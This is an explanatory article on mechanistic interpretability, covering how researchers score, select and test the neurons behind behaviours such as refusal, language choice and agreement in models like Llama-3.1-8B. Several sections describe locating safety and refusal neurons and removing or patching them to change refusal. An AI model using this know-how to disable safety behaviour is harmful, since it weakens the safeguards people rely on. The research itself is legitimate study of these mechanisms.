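# Finding the neurons behind a specific behaviour in a transformer: scoring, selection and evidence across layers

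## What a neuron is and what it means to find the ones behind a behaviour

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Some researchers try to find which neurons produce a particular behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, replying in French or making up a fact. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's output through the computations inside it. If a few hundred neurons produce a behaviour, developers can monitor, strengthen or retrain only those neurons.

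In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) list skill, knowledge, safety and hallucination neurons among the reported finds. They note that the common claim is that a small fraction of neurons both detects and controls the behaviour. Detection and control need different evidence, and knowing what a neuron computes helps explain why.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

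A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that many of these studies use, the vector has 4,096 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own: at any point it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. For layer $i$,

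$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward network). After the last layer the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the likelier the model is to produce it next.

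Attention heads carry information between token positions, while an MLP block works on each position separately. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes that, in refusal, a neuron cannot compare tokens and so cannot identify which word of a request is harmful. It can only transform or stabilise a signal already in the residual stream at its own position. Even a perfect list of neurons would therefore leave out part of how a model produces a behaviour.

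### One neuron, written out

Recent models mostly use a gated MLP, a design from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). It has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. If $x$ is the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step, and we leave out bias terms,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones end up near zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate and up matrices each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, and the down matrix turns the 14,336 back into 4,096.

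Nothing in the middle step mixes the 14,336 entries with one another, so the whole calculation splits into 14,336 separate pieces. Each piece is a neuron. Write $g_j$ and $u_j$ for the $j$-th columns of the gate and up matrices, and $d_j$ for the $j$-th row of the down matrix. Then

$$a_j = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

The neuron's activation, $a_j$, changes from token to token, but the vector $d_j$ is the same for any text, so the neuron can only add some multiple of $d_j$ to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each neuron in the older, ungated MLP works as a key-value pair. Its input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value that the match retrieves.

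In the older design the activation was never negative, but a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose $x \cdot g_j = 3$ and $x \cdot u_j = 2$. Swish of 3 is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. If $x \cdot u_j$ is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. A neuron whose output vector raises the logit of "Sorry" in the first context lowers it by a similar amount in the second (ignoring what later layers do with it), and a researcher who averages the two activations gets roughly zero. The sign also has no meaning on its own, because flipping the signs of $u_j$ and $d_j$ together leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

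The formula gives researchers two ways to work with a neuron. They can record or overwrite its activation while the model runs, or they can edit its parameters, which in Llama-3.1-8B are three vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 12,288 weights. Setting the activation to zero on every token has the same effect as setting $d_j$, $u_j$ or $g_j$ to zero in the model file; this works for $g_j$ because Swish of zero is zero. Doubling the activation has the same effect as doubling $d_j$. Overwriting the activation can also turn the neuron off for certain tokens only, or hold it at its average value, and zeroing weights can do neither.

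### How many neurons there are, and what papers count

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 8B model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 14,336, which makes 458,752 neurons. A candidate set of 0.1% is about 459 neurons, or around 14 per layer if spread evenly, and a set of 5% is nearly 23,000.

These percentages mean little until one knows what a paper has counted. *NeST* (2026), a method for tuning only safety-related neurons, uses the word for the hidden units just described. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define a neuron as any single row or column of a parameter matrix, attention matrices included. Their own derivation shows that switching off entry $k$ of the up matrix has the same effect as switching off entry $k$ of the down matrix, so one hidden unit enters their count at least twice. *SafeNexus* (2026) counts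 rows of the up or gate matrix, and *CRANE* (2026) counts columns of the MLP matrices. (Some of this is only notation. Papers differ on which way round they write a matrix, so one paper's row is another's column.)

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses a different unit, the set of weights that produces one output coordinate of any matrix, in attention or MLP. This unit is better called a "weight row". Llama-3.1-8B has 43,008 weight rows per layer and 1,376,256 in all, exactly three times the number of neurons, so 0.1% of them is 1,376. Some of these rows do not correspond to any neuron. For example, zeroing an output row of the down matrix silences one of the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP's output, to which all 14,336 neurons in the layer contribute.

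The percentage of neurons linked to safety can easily mislead when studies count different things. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) locates safety in roughly 5% of neurons, counted as MLP activations. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports less than 1%, but it counts the rows and columns of every matrix as neurons. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons it finds are in attention, which the first study did not examine. Because the two percentages have different numerators and denominators, they can't show which study found the smaller mechanism.

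In older work, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) use "neuron" in a third sense. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, it means one of the 768 coordinates of a word's vector as it leaves a layer. These coordinates are more arbitrary than hidden units. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. Hidden units can't be rotated this way because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. The difference shows up in experiments. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that makes Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects. The sets built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from coordinates of the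 MLP's output.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Someone who writes that certain neurons are responsible for refusal may be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that the neurons **predict** the behaviour, which means a classifier that sees only their activations can tell whether it will occur. Showing this requires no intervention on the model, and it does not establish that the model uses the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons for grammatical attributes such as number and gender. They modified the neurons to test which ones the model relied on most, and the ranking that best identified these was not the one that worked best for classifiers. The information the neurons encoded overlapped with the information the model used, but the two were not the same.

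A set of neurons is **necessary** for a behaviour if removing it weakens the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) sets a strict version of this test for subject–verb agreement, in which replacing a component's activations with their average should reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form to nearly zero. The effect of removal should also be compared with that of removing a random set of the same size. When Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.13% of the rows and columns in the Vicuna model, its average summarisation score across four languages fell from 26.6 to 0.37, whereas switching off the same number of random rows and columns left it at 26.7.

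**Sufficiency** covers several different experiments. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a component is sufficient if copying its activations from a matched sentence, say from one with a plural subject to one with a singular subject, shifts the predicted verb towards the matched sentence's verb. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, keep the set, remove nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, and check that the prediction survives. Eswar and colleagues zero the chosen weight rows and check whether refusal appears. The first and third experiments show that intervening on the set can cause the behaviour, but only the second shows that the set can sustain the behaviour without nearly all the other MLP neurons in its layers. A set might well pass one of these tests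 and fail another.

Last, a set is **specific** if intervening on it changes the target behaviour much more than it affects other tasks. *CRANE* defines language-specific neurons by this criterion, requiring that interference with the set hurt the target language disproportionately. Eswar and colleagues use the word differently, to mean that random weight rows, drawn in the same numbers from the same layers, do not reproduce the effect. This layer-matched random control shows that the choice of rows matters and not only their depth, but intervening on a set that passes it could still ruin the model's arithmetic.

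Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 French prompts in French, and a researcher has picked out 20 neurons that are active on French prompts and quiet on English ones. A classifier given only those 20 activations predicts the language of the reply correctly 97% of the time. When the researcher sets all 20 to zero, the model still answers 95 of the French prompts in French, so other neurons can evidently produce the same behaviour. When the researcher instead holds the 20 at their usual French level during English prompts, 90 of 100 replies come out in French. The set therefore predicts the behaviour and is enough to trigger it, but isn't necessary for it. To test whether the set is specific to French, the researcher can measure arithmetic accuracy while holding the 20 neurons high. If accuracy stays at 80%, the set looks specific, but if it drops to 40%, the neurons affect much more than French.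 A first-layer neuron that the model needs for every prompt would be necessary for French replies but not specific to them, because setting it to zero would stop sensible replies in any language.

Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured the damage from removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six gave a median of 4.99. Of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping only the six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts gave 0.053. This set is both necessary and sufficient within its layers, but the six are necessary only as a group. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would have rejected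 all six.

The hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined predict hallucination well and have a small causal effect on it. Cavus and colleagues conclude that these neurons are not uniquely necessary, because most of them have close correlates elsewhere in the network. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that their refusal rows are necessary. They argue, rightly it seems, that editing a model requires sufficiency and specificity, while presenting the rows as *the* mechanism also requires necessity.

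Specificity is hard to achieve partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that scores high for refusal may therefore also serve other functions. However, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) dispute that polysemanticity makes neurons the wrong unit to study.

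### The procedure in five steps

Some researchers start from the neurons. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for groups that are repeatedly influential together, and only afterwards asked what each group does. Starting from a known behaviour, the work goes like this:

1. **Contrast.** Collect matched inputs, one that brings out the behaviour and one that does not, and choose a single number to stand for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues pair "The parents" with "The parent" and take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". With a harmful prompt alone, as Eswar and colleagues explain, the scores would pick up neurons that process prompts in general; the matched benign prompt cancels what the two share.
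2. **Score.** Give every neuron an importance score for the behaviour, either from how its activation differs across the pairs or from an estimate of how much that activation moves the chosen number.
3. **Discount other tasks.** Score the same neurons on unrelated tasks, and mark down or drop the general-purpose ones that come out high on nearly everything.
4. **Select.** Take the top scorers as the candidate set. *SafeNexus* ranks neurons within each layer, while Eswar and colleagues pool their weight rows from all layers into one ranking, and the choice affects how concentrated the behaviour will appear to be.
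5. **Test.** Remove, amplify or transplant the candidates on inputs that played no part in choosing them. Run the same intervention on a layer-matched random control, and measure other tasks alongside the target.

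## Turning a behaviour into data: contrast pairs, target metrics and comparison tasks

Before scoring any neuron, a researcher has to choose which inputs to compare, which metric to use for the behaviour, and which other tasks to measure for comparison. These choices largely determine which neurons score highest.

### Contrast pairs

A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that this prompt contains several kinds of information: it is in English, it names a particular landmark, and it concerns a fact about a location. Ranking neurons on this prompt alone mixes neurons that process English with neurons that recall where landmarks are.

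A second prompt separates them. "The Louvre is in" keeps the language and the type of fact but changes the landmark, while an Italian version of the first prompt changes the language. Two matched inputs like these form a contrast pair.

A contrast pair for subject–verb agreement could be "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Suppose one neuron responds to prepositional phrases and has an activation of 4.0 on both prompts, while another has 3.0 on the plural prompt and 0.2 on the singular. The first neuron looks more important on the plural prompt alone, but the second ranks higher when neurons are scored by the difference across the pair, which is 0 for the first and 2.8 for the second. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes a real neuron that responds to number in layer 13 of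 Google's Gemma 2B. Its activation is positive after a plural subject, which promotes plural verbs, and negative after a singular one, which promotes singular verbs.

One pair is not enough, because "table" is singular in both sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses 400 pairs, balanced for subjects and distracting nouns, and keeps separate pairs for evaluation. It counts a model as correct only if the model ranks the right verb higher in both sentences of a pair. Early in training, the Pythia models in that study always ranked the singular verb higher. They scored less than 2% on pairs, but would have scored about 50% if each sentence had been marked separately.

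Contrast pairs are harder to match when the behaviour is loosely defined. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for neurons behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistake, by comparing prompts with wrong and correct premises. These prompts differ in their facts as well as in the pressure to agree. They tried three kinds of contrast, each of which recovered 30 to 35 of the original 50 neurons, and concluded that the neurons respond to both the facts and the pressure.

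Cancelling shared content can also hide components that the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair reveals the components that distinguish the two people, but hides those that make the model answer with a country, since both prompts call for one. Similarly, pairing a harmful request with a harmless one hides neurons that are necessary for refusal but equally active on both.

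### Choosing the number that stands for the behaviour

An obvious choice for this number, the target metric, is the log-probability of the correct answer. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$\log p(\text{are}) = z_{\text{are}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a neuron can raise this metric by promoting "are", by suppressing some unrelated word, or by promoting every verb, including "is". The metric also saturates, so further support for "are" barely changes it once the model is nearly certain. Raw probability is worse in one respect, because the effect of a logit change depends more heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

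Subtracting the log-probability of the wrong answer removes the sum:

$$\log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is}) = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$$

A neuron that adds the same amount to both verbs now scores zero. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, show how much the comparison with wrong answers matters. On 300 multiple-choice questions, they amplified the top neurons from an earlier method, which ranks neurons by the correct answer's probability over the whole vocabulary. The correct option's probability rose by 139% on average, but the wrong options' probability also rose, by 106%. When they instead ranked neurons by the correct option's probability among the four options, amplifying the top neurons raised the correct option's probability by 155% and lowered that of the wrong options by 23%.

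The logit difference can also mislead, because it improves when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. If a model strongly prefers "is" at first, an intervention that damages the model and flattens all its logits will look like progress towards "are". Checking the two logits separately exposes this. The choice of metric can also change which positions in a sentence appear important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of the subject appeared more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

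Refusals can open in many ways, so researchers often measure the margin between the logits of two word lists. Liu and colleagues subtract the average logit of words such as "Sure" from the average logit of words such as "Sorry", just before the model writes its first word. Eswar and colleagues define their margin with the highest logit in each list in the paper's text, but with the average in its algorithm. The two versions can give different results because a single very likely word can set the maximum while having less effect on the average.

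The choice of words also matters. The refusal list in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) includes "I", which could just as easily begin "I'd be happy to help". That study compares its lists with 16 control vocabularies of the same size, to check that a component favours refusal words over arbitrary ones. Liu and colleagues found that cutting their compliance list from five words to two kept 78–86% of the top 50 neurons, but switching to a different refusal word kept only 30%. They argue that a new word defines a new circuit. They may be right, but this also means that the original circuit depends partly on the word they chose.

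Their intervention results support this too. Removing the top 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B changed the format of 80% of 520 replies, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning about harm, but the model complied in only three. In this test the neurons mostly controlled how the model phrased a refusal, even though the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write for 94–100% of harmful prompts.

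Eswar and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They choose weight rows using refusal openings, and their classifier is sensitive to refusal phrasing, so a model that had learned only to *sound* like it was refusing would pass. They think this is unlikely because the effect carries over to 45 new categories of harm. This argument seems weak, since a model that opened every reply with an apology would show the same effect in those categories. They say the definitive check is a judge that recognises refusals in many forms.

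A judge, usually another language model, labels the whole response. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared such labels with the log-probability of "I can't". The log-probability was higher for a randomly chosen refused prompt than for a randomly chosen non-refused one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Judges need clear rules for borderline responses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content as compliance, and an on-topic answer without the actionable details as refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) adds a category for partial compliance, and selects its judge by comparing two models on 100 human-labelled responses.

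A yes-or-no label stays the same when a neuron moves the model only halfway towards refusing, and researchers cannot easily trace the label back to individual activations. A sensible compromise is to find candidate neurons with a logit difference or margin, then test them with a judge. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly prefer continuous metrics for exploring and accept yes-or-no metrics for confirming.

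### Choosing the token position

The researcher must also choose which tokens to read activations from. Many studies use the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, for example, scores neurons by how well their last-token activations separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The last token is convenient when two prompts differ in length, because their other tokens don't line up.

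Scoring neurons only at the last token can miss the ones that act earlier in the sentence. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found a subject-verb agreement circuit of 18 neurons in Pythia-1b. Ten of them act at the subject ("key" or "keys"), and an attention head carries the number information from there to the other eight, which act at the last token, where the model predicts the verb.

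In *ADAG*, which presents a system for automatically describing circuits, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often each layer's top contributing MLP neuron sits at an earlier token than the one making the prediction. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 web documents and estimated how much every MLP neuron contributed to the logit of the actual next token. The top contributor was at an earlier token more than half the time in the first layer, and less often in later layers.

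The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, and neurons in later layers depended increasingly on text further back. Scoring neurons only at the last token therefore undercounts early layers and can make a behaviour appear later in the network than it is. These measurements come from ordinary web text, so they do not show how large the undercount is for refusal or any other specific behaviour. A fairly simple remedy is to measure the target metric at the last token but score neurons at every token.

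If the answer has several tokens, the researcher can add up their log-probabilities. This captures more of the answer, but once a model has written the first piece of a word such as "France", the remaining tokens mostly complete the spelling, so neurons involved in spelling may enter the ranking. The researcher can also take each neuron's maximum activation over all positions. This detects a neuron that is active on only one crucial word, but longer prompts give every neuron more chances to reach a high value, so prompts on the two sides of the contrast should have similar lengths.

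### Lucky answers

A model can answer correctly without doing the task. On a four-option question, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model that tends to answer "A" will usually be right when A is correct. Neurons that produce these answers would then score as if they helped with the task.

NeuronLLM, the method of Li and colleagues, presents each question three times with the options shuffled and adds up each neuron's scores across the three versions. A neuron that simply promotes the letter A gains points when A is correct and loses them otherwise. In evaluation, the model counts as understanding a question only if it answers at least two of the three versions correctly. This reduces the effect of luck, but a model guessing at random would still pass about 16% of the time.

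The method also separates neurons that support the correct answer from neurons that inhibit it. It uses five questions per task, takes the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring neurons on each question, and discards any that support one answer but inhibit another. It then sums each remaining neuron's scores and keeps the top 100 and bottom 100. Li and colleagues set supportive neurons to zero and doubled inhibitory ones to worsen performance, and did the reverse to improve it. Each intervention used 100 neurons in total. The table gives relative changes, averaged over four tasks: identifying types of names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

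| Model | Accuracy when worsened | Questions understood when worsened | Accuracy when improved | Questions understood when improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −51.4% | −66.5% | +16.7% | +31.0% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −54.2% | −66.2% | +22.8% | +18.9% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −33.0% | −40.0% | +9.2% | +7.1% |

For LLaMA 2-7B, these drops bring three of the tasks to about 28% accuracy, close to chance. Sentiment falls from 56% to about 19%, which is worse than chance, so the intervention must do more than erase task-relevant information.

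The comparison favours NeuronLLM because its figures are the best of eleven mixtures of supportive and inhibitory neurons, while the strongest rival method used only supportive ones. NeuronLLM still has an advantage when it uses only supportive neurons. It lowers LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy by 42.1%, compared with 34.6% for the rival, and LLaMA 2-13B's by 22.8%, compared with 4.6%.

### Choosing comparison tasks

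A test of specificity is too easy to pass when the comparison tasks are very different from the target task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used contrast pairs to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, against 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% elsewhere. Disrupting a set of agreement neurons would therefore probably leave arithmetic intact even if those neurons served grammar in general, so testing for that requires other grammatical tasks.

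Near neighbours are less obvious for refusal. One is evaluation awareness, in which a model writes that it may be undergoing a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) intervened on neurons for this behaviour in QwQ-32B, using questions where the model never mentioned a test. Refusal still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, while intervening on matched random neurons left it at 54.5%. Another neighbour is the harmless request that sounds dangerous, which a model should answer.

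Tests on general text, near neighbours of the target behaviour and unrelated skills reveal different kinds of damage, as Eswar and colleagues' refusal edits to Llama-3.1-8B show. The edits for hate and crime seemed to do little damage when measured on general text and matched harmless prompts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts each next word) rose by only 2 to 4 points, and the model refused at most 8% of the matched prompts. But refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points.

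The model must also be able to do the comparison tasks, because accuracy that starts at chance has little room to fall. Li and colleagues chose their evaluation questions so that LLaMA 2-7B could answer half of them, which left room for performance to rise or fall.

### A checklist of failures

| Sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| The same neurons top the ranking for unrelated behaviours | The two inputs differ in more than the behaviour, or there is no contrast |
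| Changing one word in a list replaces most of the top neurons | The metric follows a word more than the behaviour |
| The logit difference improves while the correct answer's logit falls | The intervention is damaging the model |
| The margin moves but a judge's labels do not | The neurons control opening phrases |
| Almost no early-layer neurons appear | The researcher scored only the last token |
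| Longer prompts give higher scores | Taking the maximum over positions favours length |
| Correct answers disappear when the options change order | The model was guessing or favouring a letter |
| Distant tasks hold steady but similar ones collapse | The neurons serve a broader function |

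## Scoring neurons by activation and weight statistics

The importance scores that take the least compute need only forward passes, not gradients. The researcher runs text through the model, records activations and sometimes multiplies them by weights.

### Mean activation difference

Let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the two sides of a set of contrast pairs, with $D^+$ the side that brings out the behaviour. The simplest score for neuron $j$ is

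$$s_j = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} a_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} a_j(x)$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation at a chosen token or the average over all tokens. One forward pass per prompt covers every neuron, so 200 contrast pairs take 400 passes however large the model is.

A neuron can score zero even if it is strongly active on every harmful request and inactive on every harmless one, because positive and negative activations cancel in an average. The score also ignores scale, so a neuron that goes from 20 to 21 gets the same score as one that goes from 0 to 1. Dividing by the neuron's standard deviation corrects for scale but doesn't prevent the cancellation.

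### Comparing a model before and after safety training

A contrast can also be between two versions of one model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, later published as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b on ordinary conversations, then trained each to prefer harmless answers using direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses.

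For each prompt, the model from before safety training wrote a response, and both versions then read that same response. This lets the researcher compare activations token by token. The change score is the root mean square difference over all $T$ response tokens:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_j^{\text{before}}(t) - a_j^{\text{after}}(t)\big)^2}$$

Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling. Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts, which gave about 40,000 activations per neuron. The main requirement is access to both versions of the model, which outside researchers often lack.

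To test the top neurons, they developed dynamic activation patching. Ordinary patching covers a single next-token prediction, but the safety of an answer depends on the whole response. At each step, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and stored the candidate neurons' activations. They then ran the earlier model on the same text with those activations copied in, added its predicted token to the text, and repeated. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) reuses this procedure to look for neurons behind inflated benchmark scores in models that have already seen the test questions.

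Patching about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the neurons in Llama2-7b, 4.4% in Mistral-7b and 2.9% in Gemma-7b) restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. This figure depends on the metric. The table uses ratings from a separate model trained to judge harm, where lower is safer, and the last column shows how much of safety training's improvement patching reproduced.

| Model and test set | Before safety training | Patched | After safety training | Improvement reproduced |
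|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7b, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7b, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama2-7b, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral-7b, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma-7b, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

These are still large effects. A layer-matched random control had no effect, and the effect quickly disappeared for sets of 20,000 neurons taken from further down the ranking. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the candidate sets overlapped by more than 95%.

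However, the training method favours this result because it changed the models only by learning scaling factors for activations in the MLP blocks. This kept each neuron's weights fixed, so neuron 500 was the same neuron in both versions, but it also prevented safety training from altering the attention weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would happen with full fine-tuning. The score also does not show what the neurons do. The output vectors of the top neurons promote food words, conjunctions or closing brackets, and nothing obviously related to safety.

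They then repeated the search with models trained to be helpful instead of harmless. The safety and helpfulness sets shared about 15,000 neurons, whereas two random sets of 20,000 in Llama2-7b would share about 1,100. The safety ranking correlated much less with the reasoning ranking, so the score does not simply pick out neurons that change under any training.

Safety and helpfulness require different activations in the shared neurons. When Chen and colleagues copied the helpful model's activations into the safety-trained Llama2-7b, on the shared neurons only, its helpfulness rating rose by 9.3 and its harm rating by 9.7. Patching in the opposite direction made the helpful model safer but less helpful, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that this conflict explains the "alignment tax", the helpfulness a model loses through safety training. The conflict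 also means the candidate set is not specific to safety. The change score could not have revealed this conflict, because squaring removes the direction of each change.

### Language activation probability entropy

Some behaviours have many alternatives instead of two sides. A model may reply in any of dozens of languages, and a neuron for French should be active on French and quiet on all the others. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a score for this case called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It has four steps:

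1. Run text in each language through the model and record how often the neuron fires. In a gated MLP, firing means that the gate part of the activation, $\text{Swish}(x \cdot g_j)$, is above zero. Call this rate $p_j^k$ for language $k$.
2. Divide each rate by the sum over all languages, so that the results add up to 1: $q_j^k = p_j^k / \sum_{k'} p_j^{k'}$.
3. Take the entropy, $-\sum_k q_j^k \log q_j^k$. It is low when one language accounts for most of the firing and highest when all languages contribute equally.
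4. Discard neurons that fire rarely in every language, and keep the 1% with the lowest entropy. A selected neuron belongs to each language in which its firing rate exceeds a threshold.

Here is the calculation for two invented neurons and three languages, using natural logarithms.

| | English | French | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, firing rate | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.04 | |
| Neuron A, after dividing by 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
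| Neuron B, firing rate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Neuron B, after dividing by 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.09 |

The maximum entropy for three languages is 1.10, so neuron B fires at nearly the same rate in all three, while neuron A is a good candidate for a French-specific neuron. A neuron that fired on only 0.9% of French tokens and 0.05% of the others would have the same entropy as A, so the fourth step needs a minimum firing rate. Tang and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which is 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2 model.

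LAPE needs only forward passes, but it needs many of them. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language. In their tests, firing rates worked better than average activations. When they put average activations into the same formula, switching off the neurons it selected for Indonesian also damaged the model's Spanish.

The selected neurons influence the output language. LLaMA-2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian 40% of the time, and raising the activations of its Indonesian neurons to their usual level on Indonesian text increased this to 99%.

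Later results depend heavily on what counts as success. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report an average success rate above 90%, but they count any rise in the probability of the target-language answer relative to the source-language answer as a success. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used a stricter test. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages and checked which language it replied in. Switching off the input language's neurons and adding the target language's average activations to that language's neurons worked in 55.4% of cases. Overwriting the activations with those averages instead worked in 42.8%.

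Controlling a model's output language does not reliably improve its ability in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, overwrote LAPE neurons in two models and found gains of less than one percentage point for low-resource languages on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On Chinese reading questions, holding Llama 3.1's Chinese neurons at their average level cut exact answers from 56% to 10%. Gurgurov and colleagues report modest gains on several tasks from adding activations, but Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy on a commonsense test by 3 to 7 points on average, depending on the model.

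LAPE has two further weaknesses. Its scores depend on which languages the researcher includes, as Mondal and colleagues point out. If neuron A also fires on 70% of Spanish tokens, adding Spanish to the comparison raises its entropy from 0.39 to 0.90. LAPE also reduces every activation to its sign. A neuron whose activation is always positive but five times as high in French therefore looks the same in every language, as does one whose activation is always negative but far lower in French.

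*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much this second weakness matters by comparing each neuron's full range of activations across languages. Most of the English neurons it finds have a negative average activation on English text. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE's 61 English neurons could switch replies into English 97% of the time, but out of English only 1% of the time. The neurons with negative averages could switch replies out of English 75% of the time.

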